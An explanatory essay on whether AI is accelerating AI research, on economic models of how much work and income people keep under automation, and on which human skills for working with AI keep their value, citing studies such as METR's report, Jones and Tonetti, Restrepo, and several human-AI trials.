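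Even taken at face value, a twelvefold uplift would not put the loop over the threshold. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the blogger dprkay reads the recent trend on METR's graph as 29 points a year. At that rate, if reported productivity doubled in three months, it doubled over about 7 points. That is a little under 10% per point, before allowing for experiments that still need chips.

METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in.

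Outsiders can check very little of this, because Anthropic redacted a report of about 100 pages, removing most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was able to disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted material, and did so. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the redactions on safety and commercial grounds but accepts that they make METR's work harder to check. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR also said Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, so METR was evidently willing to contradict the company.

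### A speed-up is not yet an acceleration that sustains itself

AI tools can double the speed of progress without causing a lasting acceleration. Suppose they double a company's research effort once, while that effort otherwise keeps tripling every year. The company's algorithms improve faster for a time, but the easy discoveries run out sooner, and the rate of improvement returns to its old level. The company ends up about seven and a half months ahead of where it would have been (ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63 years). Acceleration lasts only if each new model keeps raising research effort by enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of making discoveries.

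Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, writes in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that he is now much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. He thinks a twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but not a bottleneck that appears a little later, which he always thought more plausible. The table on bottlenecks shows why he is cautious. If labour is a poor substitute for compute, twelve times the labour would raise research effort 1.85-fold, close to the speed-up METR measured, but no amount of labour could more than double it.

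The speed-up itself may have come from training models to reason at large scale rather than from coding agents. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running thread of comments, points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. Each company's pace of improvement may have doubled once, Anthropic's later than OpenAI's.

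OpenAI's own figures lend this some support. Its internal index has risen only a little faster since August 2025 than Epoch AI's index of the frontier has since late 2024. OpenAI also uses AI heavily in its research, so if AI assistance had doubled the pace at Anthropic, one might expect a jump at OpenAI too. But an average over more than a year could hide a recent jump, and the two companies' indexes may not share a scale. dprkay proposes a mixed account, in which progress jumped when Anthropic moved to the larger Mythos models and then followed a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. This also fits METR's graph well.

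METR lists a related reason for doubt, that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But if AI assistance did not cause the speed-up, something else made research more productive, which Davidson notes would be evidence of a higher return to research. If r were 2 instead of 1, the threshold would fall from 15% to under 8% per point, so under the sceptical explanation AI would need to contribute less before progress sustained itself.

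In September 2026, two months before METR published, Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain an acceleration. Using labour's one-third share of costs gives a factor of about 5, at the bottom of his range. A factor of 10 would mean that AI had raised research effort only about 1.3-fold over those 16 ECI points, which is hard to reconcile with METR's findings unless nostalgebraist is right about their cause. The uncorrected 9% falls short by a factor of only 1.7. The evidence currently fits best with a loop that is below the threshold but getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues expected this before METR's report, and the two people who wrote the note for METR could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

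### Measurements that would decide it

The most useful number would be u, the extra research effort that a better model brings. A company could measure it by randomly giving some teams its newest model and others an older one, then comparing what they achieve. Successive models are often too similar for this to work. With models one ECI point apart, the company would have to distinguish a 9% gain from a 15% gain, and research output varies far more than that between teams. The difference would be easier to see with models five points apart. At 9% per point, the teams with the newer model would get about 1.5 times as much done as the others, compared with about 2.2 times at the threshold.

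Testing for bottlenecks requires a different experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, or, more cheaply, running the same experiment with AI labour in place of human labour. It would cost even less for a company to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If neither change would help much alone but both together would double progress, labour and compute are complements, and a lack of compute will soon limit automated researchers. Managers could be wrong, but their answers would be better evidence than estimates of σ inferred from old prices.

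The paper also recommends that companies publish the computing power used for models trained since 2024, how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents, and what share of their technical advances AI produced. Recording which kinds of algorithm AI improves would help researchers distinguish a temporary acceleration from a lasting one. The ECI consists largely of tasks that a computer can mark, so researchers would have to compare these figures with records of ordinary work to find out whether an acceleration extends beyond such tasks.

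Progress at other companies provides a test of nostalgebraist's explanation. If AI assistance is the main cause, progress at OpenAI and Google should speed up again as their agents improve, without any new training method. If reasoning training is the cause, Anthropic's pace should stay near its new level.

Anthropic has promised to publish its own analysis, but a company has good reason to keep some of these numbers secret, since competitors could use them to decide where to invest. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, wants Congress to subpoena the full METR report. The managers' answers would be easier to release, because they could show whether compute is about to become a bottleneck without revealing how anyone trains a model.

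## Whether people keep a share of the work

The division of work between people and AI could settle even if AI keeps improving. People have lost most of their tasks to machines before and kept most of the income. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that machines did a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and about four-fifths in 2023. Labour's share of income fell only from 65% to 58%. (They asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call "heroic".)

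Economists have two main explanations for this. People may have found new tasks as they lost old ones, or the tasks they kept may have become more valuable. Either process could fail if AI learns to do nearly everything.

### New tasks for old ones

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the standard model of the first explanation. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, treat the economy as a range of tasks from N − 1 to N, ordered from oldest to newest. Machines do the tasks below a point I and people do the rest. Automation raises I. Inventing new tasks raises N, and the oldest tasks drop out. In the simplest version, in which every task receives the same share of spending,

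labour's share of income = N − I

People keep a constant share of tasks only if the creation of new tasks (N) keeps pace with automation (I). Acemoglu and Restrepo found a force that can keep the two rising at the same speed. Automation makes labour cheaper relative to machines, so firms gain less from automating the next task and more from inventing tasks for people. But if machines are cheap enough compared with wages, automation outpaces the creation of new tasks until machines do everything.

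Suppose an economy has 100 equally valuable tasks, and people do 60 of them. Each year AI takes over three of those 60, three new tasks appear, and three already automated tasks become obsolete. The table shows how many tasks people do, depending on how long they keep each new one.

| Year | People keep new tasks for 20 years | People keep new tasks for 2 years | AI takes new tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|
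| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 60 | 51 | 45 |
| 10 | 60 | 36 | 30 |
| 20 | 60 | 6 | 0 |
| 30 | 60 | 6 | 0 |

In the long run, the number of tasks people do equals the number of new ones per year multiplied by the years they keep each. If they keep each new task for only two years, they need 30 new tasks a year to keep doing 60. Labour's share would be stable, but everyone would have to learn a new job every two years, much as Nate Jones expects of people who work at the boundary.

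Even before modern AI, the creation of new tasks had stopped keeping pace with automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, attribute three decades of slower American employment growth to faster automation, weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth. People have still found plenty of new work, for example as web developers and data scientists. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, therefore warn that anyone who extrapolates from a list of today's tasks may expect full automation too soon. But they also point out that people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities. Once machines have all of these abilities, they can do any new task a person could.

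### The tasks that hold back the rest

The second explanation doesn't depend on new tasks. The space shuttle Challenger was destroyed in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings failed in the cold, although its other parts were far more sophisticated. Charles Jones thinks economies have similar weak links. His example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) is a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

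Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed:

new output ÷ old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is those tasks' share of the economy's costs, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks, so a low σ means that one task can hardly substitute for another.

| Tasks that become free and unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
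|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| All cognitive labour (a third) | +19% | +50% | +238% |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. The 19% also appears in Jones's summer 2026 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). The figure is surprisingly small, partly because the calculation leaves everyone who used to do cognitive work idle. If some of them became nurses or builders, output would rise further.

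As machines make everything else abundant, the tasks that still need people become the weak links in production, and their scarcity can command high pay. Jones and Tonetti simulate three long-run outcomes. If people permanently keep 3% of tasks, labour's share of income eventually approaches 100%. If machines do every task, it falls to zero. In an intermediate case, the share of tasks people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, but labour still receives about 64% of income. Even if AI does nearly all of a programmer's old job, she could therefore still earn well from the small part it can't do.

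In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth in the three cases looks the same for about 75 years if automation follows the pattern of American business since 1950. If machines everywhere instead improve as fast as in the computer industry, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even this fast version is too slow. It forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it takes from the paper. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. The weak-links argument holds however quickly AI improves, but the 75-year figure depends on future automation resembling past automation, which the optimists deny.

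### If AI can do everything essential

Restrepo (2025) has since studied what happens if no human weak link is left. His paper, *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do any job given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and supplementary if it can. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but some supplementary work stays entirely human because automating it isn't worth the computing power.

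People still earn wages in this economy, but nobody pays a worker more than a computer would cost to do the same work. In Restrepo's long run, this limit on wages is fixed because algorithms have stopped improving. Before then, it could fall quickly. If computing costs fell by three quarters each year, the rate Genewein and colleagues calculate, work that a computer could do for $100,000 a year would cost about $1,600 a year three years later.

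Labour's share of income has a ceiling too:

labour's share ≤ H / (Q + H)

Q is the world's computing power and H is the computing power needed to replicate everyone's work. Restrepo cites estimates of about 10²¹ operations a second for Q, and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. With eight billion people, H is between 8,000 and 8 million times as large as Q, so for now the ceiling is almost 100%. If Q grew 3.3 times a year, as the stock of AI chips has, the ceiling would fall to 50% in roughly 8 to 13 years. At 1.5 times a year, it would take 22 to 39 years. AI may need far more or far less computing power than a brain for the same work, so these estimates are very rough. They also assume that AI can already do all essential work, which it can't.

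Trammell and Korinek reach a similar result without measuring people in computing power. They find that labour's share generally falls to zero once machines can readily replace people in production, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one. Suppose people produce 60 units a year and machines produce 40, and the machines' output doubles every two years. After ten years the machines produce 1,280 units, and labour's share has fallen from 60% to 4.5% even though nobody's pay has been cut.

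Wages could rise or fall. If human work still complements machines even slightly, wages rise quickly while labour's share of income vanishes. But if machines are perfect substitutes for people and both need the same limited land or minerals, wages can fall towards zero. They can also fall if investors buy robots instead of equipment for workers.

Trammell and Korinek also give a reason to doubt that Acemoglu and Restrepo's balance would last. If a machine can do a job at any finite cost, economic growth will eventually push the wage for that job above the cost of the machine. Automating only research would probably leave labour a positive share, but even that could speed up the invention of machines that do the remaining work.

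Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn more than in a world without AGI. They could move to a zone without it and produce what they produced before, so they would stay in the AGI economy only if it paid at least as well. He concedes that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with machines for land or energy. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, object that he compares the AGI economy with one that has no automation at all, while today's workers already benefit from a great deal of it. They add that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

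Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computers could replace athletes, because people watch sport for the human struggle. And AI may be able to do a job long before it is cheap enough to use. They cite a study of computer vision which estimated that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. If the cost fell by three quarters every year, the wait would be half as long.

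The transition also matters to workers, and its effect on wages depends on what limits automation. If computing power is the limit, Restrepo expects wages to adjust gradually as people move to tasks that machines haven't reached. If algorithms are the limit, a worker with a rare skill that hasn't yet been automated can earn a large premium, but her pay drops suddenly once a new system learns it.

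### Why comparative advantage is not enough

Even if AI is better than people at everything, people will have a comparative advantage in something whenever the two differ in what they are relatively good at. This is a common reply to the arguments above, but it guarantees much less than it seems to.

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can draft 100 contracts or check 40, and a lawyer can draft one or check two. In the time each takes to check one contract, the AI could draft two and a half and the lawyer half of one. She should therefore check contracts and leave the drafting to the AI. But her hour of checking saves the AI only three minutes. If an hour of the AI's time costs $10, no client who could use the AI instead would pay her more than 50 cents for that hour.

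Now suppose a new version of the AI can check 400 contracts an hour but still drafts only 100. It can check four contracts in the time it takes to draft one, so the AI should do the checking. The lawyer's comparative advantage is now in drafting, and an hour of her work is worth ten cents. People may therefore lose their comparative advantage in oversight if AI improves faster at checking than at producing.

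AI also doesn't have to leave any task entirely to people. If only people did some essential task, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew, so it would become worth using AI for that task too. The idea that some tasks would be left entirely to people comes from David Ricardo's theory of trade, but Restrepo notes that the theory allows a very large country to make both goods and set their prices.

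A human share of oversight would need some other support, such as a law requiring a person's approval or customers who insist on it. Trammell and Korinek mention Korinek's conjecture that people may stay in demand for childcare, sport, the arts and religious services, and as the final judges of what values AI should follow. They note that Americans still spend a good deal on horses and sailboats, but they say economic theory can't predict what old-fashioned human services will be worth.

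### How much paid work AI can do

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

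An invented example shows what that rise could mean for a freelancer. A client normally pays her $600 for a project. An AI attempt costs $20, and the client pays someone $60 to check the result and hires the freelancer if it fails. At a success rate of 2.5%, trying the AI first costs an average of $665, more than hiring her directly. At 41.3%, the average falls to $432. Trying the AI first saves money once the success rate exceeds about 13%, which the best systems passed at some point during those 13 months. At 41.3%, people would still receive an average of $412 per project, including the $60 for checking, but that is about a third less than the original $600.

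The index leaves out work that depends on talking to the client or working in a team, so real projects are often harder to hand over than the ones it includes. Checking also takes more work when mistakes are hard to see.

Epoch AI set a higher standard in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), grading six recent models by hand on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

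The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is the most important weakness for anyone hoping to let models do the checking, since a reviewer with that bias would approve work that a person should have sent back. A single research group ran the test and judged the results by its own standard, so a company with more routine work might find that the models do better.

### What has happened to employment

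AI's effects on jobs have been much smaller than its gains on these tests. Customer support is one of the easiest kinds of office work to automate, yet global call center employment was only 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, a loss of about 2% a year, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs (2026). The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

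Employment has kept growing in the Philippines, a centre of the industry. The Straits Times (2026), in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, reports the industry association's figure of about 60,000 extra workers in 2025. This doesn't necessarily contradict Revelio, because the association also counts firms that do other office work for foreign clients, and companies in rich countries may still be moving jobs to the Philippines while total employment shrinks. But it shows that a country can gain jobs for some time in an occupation that AI is good at.

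Two studies from 2025 give more precise estimates. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare workers of different ages within the same firms. Its first version found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022, with no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, by Humlum and Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. It found no significant effect on earnings or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

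Both results could be right. If young people make up a tenth of an occupation, a 13% fall in their employment reduces the total by only 1.3%. Companies may also find it easier to stop hiring beginners than to dismiss experienced staff, whose knowledge of the business a model lacks. But technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterwards, and comparing workers within the same firm may not fully remove that effect. Neither study covers the much more capable agents of 2026.

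Evidence from 2026 hasn't settled whether AI is reducing employment. Most executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite had seen no effect. But Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* reports that prominent economists surveyed by *The Wall Street Journal* were almost evenly divided on whether AI is already reducing employment. Jason Furman called the overall effect "small to zero", while David Autor expected effects within five to ten years. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* advises scepticism about even the most robust findings, because earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data.

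### How long a human role may last

The evidence is consistent with people keeping a role in most paid work for at least the next few years. The best model still fails on more than half of the freelance projects, no model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, and even call centres have lost only about one job in twenty. These figures are a poor guide to the 2030s, because the success rate on freelance projects rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, and employment could fall much faster once AI is reliable enough for companies to reorganise around it.

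Work at the boundary looks less secure than work in general. The techniques for prompting language models that people learned in 2023 stayed useful for only about two years. If people keep new kinds of boundary work for only a year or two, the task model implies that they need a very large and constant supply of it to keep their share of the work. Nobody has measured how quickly such tasks appear or how long people keep them.

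A permanent role for people depends on whether any essential task will always need a person, and employment data can't show that in advance. If such a task exists, Jones and Tonetti's model suggests that people could do very little of the work and still receive most of the income. If not, Restrepo's model implies that people could go on working for generations while their share of income shrank to almost nothing. Growth figures could look much the same in both cases for the next few decades. Pay would be a better early sign, especially for people who check AI's work, because their pay should rise if their work is what limits output and fall towards the cost of computing if it isn't.

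## Which human skills keep their value

As AI changes, some skills will stay useful for much longer than others. Nate Jones thinks skill at the boundary lasts even though knowledge of any one system doesn't, but whether he is right depends on which skill he means. A trick for getting good answers from one model may stop working with the next release, and knowing how current agents fail helps only until developers fix the failures. The ability to judge when to trust a system and how to check it might carry over between models. Domain expertise, such as a lawyer's knowledge of contracts, changes with the field more than with the AI. Somebody also has to set the goal and answer for the result, whichever system does the work.

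### How long a head start lasts

Skills go out of date in ordinary careers too. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, used job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how quickly employers changed the skills they asked for in each occupation. American graduates in applied technical subjects such as computer science and engineering start out earning much more than other graduates, but they lose about half of that advantage in their first decade of work. Deming and Noray argue that the advantage shrinks because technical workers keep learning on the job, but their existing skills go out of date faster than other graduates' skills do.

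A simple version of this race allows a rough comparison between skills. Suppose a worker learns at a steady rate L and loses a fixed fraction δ of her useful knowledge K each month:

dK/dt = L − δ · K

Her knowledge levels off at L/δ, where new learning only replaces what has gone out of date. If a colleague learns at the same rate but started six months earlier, his lead halves with every half-life of the knowledge. The table measures knowledge in months of learning, and its half-lives are only examples. Three months roughly fits Jones's claim that the skill expires every quarter, and ten years is close to how fast technical graduates lose their pay advantage.

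| Half-life of the knowledge | Most a person can hold | Lead from a six-month head start | The same lead a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.3 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 years | 35 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| 10 years | 173 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

If a skill has a half-life of three months, the early starter's lead shrinks within a year to what a newcomer learns in about six days. A lasting advantage would have to come from the habit of testing new systems.

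There is a little evidence that people get better at using AI with experience. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes Anthropic's analysis of a million conversations and other requests to Claude from one week in February 2026. People who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded about 10% more often than newer users, even after Anthropic allowed for differences in task, model and country. But people who get poor results may give up before six months, which would make the remaining users look better even if nobody had learned anything.

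### Judging what AI can do

In 2023, researchers gave some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4 and compared their work with that of the rest. AI improved performance by as much as 40% on tasks within its abilities, according to MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*. On a task just outside them, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. The researchers called the frontier "jagged" because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the study no longer shows where the frontier is. People may still have trouble seeing it, because a wrong answer from a good model can look just like a right one.

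Experience on the job only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. Their accuracy was about 80% when the suggestions were right and between 20% and 45% when they were wrong. More experienced radiologists were better at resisting the wrong suggestions, but many still followed them.

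People also misjudge how much AI helps them with work they know well. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

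This is more striking because the programmers could choose not to use the AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help, so with perfect judgement they would have been no slower than without it. Outside experts' predictions were no better. Economists predicted a 39% time saving and machine-learning specialists 38%. The programmers were using early-2025 tools in large codebases they knew very well, which is close to the hardest case for AI, and fewer than half had used the main tool before.

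METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, starting in August 2025. Ten programmers from the original trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits the saving was 4%, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. METR thinks AI now speeds programmers up, and by more than its data show.

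The second trial also offers weak evidence that programmers have some idea of where AI helps. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten a lot. They seem to have been better at ranking tasks by how much AI would help than at estimating how much time they would save, and a good ranking may be enough for deciding which tasks to hand over.

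Telling people how accurate an AI is may not change how much they rely on it. In the experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants who received information about an AI's accuracy had somewhat better beliefs about it afterwards, but gave its advice about the same weight as other participants did. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people also carry expectations over from one task to the next. Someone who has just watched a model write a fluent letter may trust it too much with a budget. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' opinions of a model depended on whether it had met their expectations, not on the quality of its output. Using AI often therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration, the match between how reliable people think a system is and how reliable it is.

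### When an update makes knowledge wrong

Accurate knowledge of an AI's weaknesses can suddenly become outdated. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with an online game in which workers decided whether objects were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended answers and was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer computed for them, but earned nothing for that object. The game assigned defects at random, so workers couldn't learn to spot them, but they could learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

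After 75 of the 150 rounds, some workers got a new Marvin that was right 85% of the time. Their teams earned more if it made no new kinds of mistake, but if it did, then until the workers learned the new pattern, they earned less than teams that had kept the old Marvin.

Under these payments, outdated knowledge of Marvin's mistakes can cost a worker most of her earnings. Suppose she knows exactly which 20 objects in every 100 Marvin gets wrong. She accepts its answer on the other 80 and earns $3.20. The new Marvin makes only 15 mistakes, but suppose they all fall among the 80 objects on which she trusts it. She now earns $2.60 from 65 right answers and loses $2.40 on the 15 wrong ones, which leaves her 20 cents. If the 15 mistakes had all been among the original 20, she would still have earned $3.20 at first, and $3.40 once she noticed the improvement.

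Developers can easily produce such updates by accident. Bansal and colleagues retrained models that predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, using 5,000 examples instead of 200. The new models were better overall, but they failed on between 24% and 60% of the cases that the old ones had got right. Penalizing new mistakes during training reduced the problem, at first with little loss of accuracy. These were small models, so the percentages may not apply to today's language models.

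Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, later tested whether people notice an update. They had 252 people match portraits from the American Civil War with the help of one of two face-recognition models, and sometimes switched the model between rounds without warning. The newer model was much better at ranking the right faces near the top. Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed in 49% of cases, no better than chance. They found 63% of the available matches with the newer model and 56% with the older one, and made about as many false matches with both. Participants had no time to learn the older model's weaknesses first, so this doesn't directly replicate the Marvin experiment. But it suggests that people can miss a large improvement as well as a new kind of mistake.

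Mohanty and colleagues also let ten regular users of a photo-identification site switch openly between the two models. Seven preferred the newer one. Their explanations contradicted one another, for instance over which model gave more weight to facial features, so people can evidently know that a system has changed without knowing how.

Other studies suggest that people can be slow to adjust their trust when a system gets better or worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) describes research in which users often went on trusting a system after an update had made it worse. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), as few as five confident mistakes lowered people's trust over many later interactions. When OpenAI released GPT-5, the share of Reddit posts complaining of worse performance rose by 9.3 percentage points, according to *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery,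 and Excitement* (2026), even though the model scored higher on benchmarks than its predecessors. These complaints are weak evidence of whether trust lagged behind performance, because some users may have met new mistakes in the tasks they relied on, and others were annoyed that OpenAI had removed features.

When new models are released more often, people spend more of their time relearning. If a person needs four weeks to learn where a new model fails, she works with outdated knowledge about 15% of the time when a release comes every six months, and half the time when one comes every eight weeks.

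### What expertise in the subject adds

Domain expertise has the best evidence of keeping its value, at least in work with coding agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript, rated how well the user understood the task, and judged whether the session had succeeded. Anthropic counted a success as verified only if hard evidence, such as passing tests, also supported it. It then compared sessions matched by kind of work, estimated value, subject and month.

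| | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Gave up after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, and experts did only modestly better than intermediates. Knowing how to program mattered less than knowing the subject. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success rate of 34%, and everyone else 29%. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but can tell Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce, and who catches the month-end case it gets wrong.

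The method could exaggerate the effect. The rating of the user's expertise and much of the evidence of success come from the same transcript, so a user may look more expert simply because the session went well. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards. Still, the rating method is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, which is about twofold on the strictest measure and also appears on the looser ones.

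Expertise helps only while a person knows something the AI doesn't. Margondai and colleagues report a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people and AI working together with whichever did better alone. When people were the stronger partner, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. Most of the experiments used simple systems from before modern language models, and their results varied widely. But a similar problem appeared in a trial with GPT-4, where doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

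These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because a person who gives a coding agent a task contributes something different from a doctor who second-guesses a diagnosis. In a typical session, the user made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it, though these figures show only how people divide decisions now. Margondai and colleagues draw a similar distinction within "judgement". Deciding what one wants is a different skill from checking whether one has got it, and there is no obvious reason why relying on AI should weaken the first.

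In his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick compares directing AI agents to management and reports that a quarter of OpenAI's staff run at least four agents at once every week. Being accountable for results is harder to study than setting goals, because it depends on who the law and customers hold responsible. No experiment could show that people will always keep that role.

### Why the skill of checking may run short

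AI already seems to be creating more checking work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual output had risen, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. The people who check this work usually learned how by doing it themselves. If beginners now hand it to AI, they may never become good enough to check it.

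A better AI may not reduce the number of errors that remain after review if human reviewers become less skilled. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right and an experienced reviewer catches 80% of its mistakes, so two errors remain. If the AI improves to 95 but the next generation of reviewers catches only half of its mistakes, an average of 2.5 errors remain.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether relying on AI prevents people from learning. 52 programmers did two tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is nearer 15 percentage points.) The largest difference was in debugging, the skill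 a person most needs to check an agent's code. The group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them unaided. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

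| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

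The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and took no longer. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

Experiments in other subjects had broadly similar results. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for more help with logic puzzles when it was cheap, and that those who asked did worse once it was removed. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 97 people played a game with AI help and then without it. Those who did better with help tended to do slightly worse alone (correlation −0.31). As a group, the 97 did not reliably beat people who had never had help, but they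 rated their own success more highly. People may therefore not notice when their skills have stopped growing.

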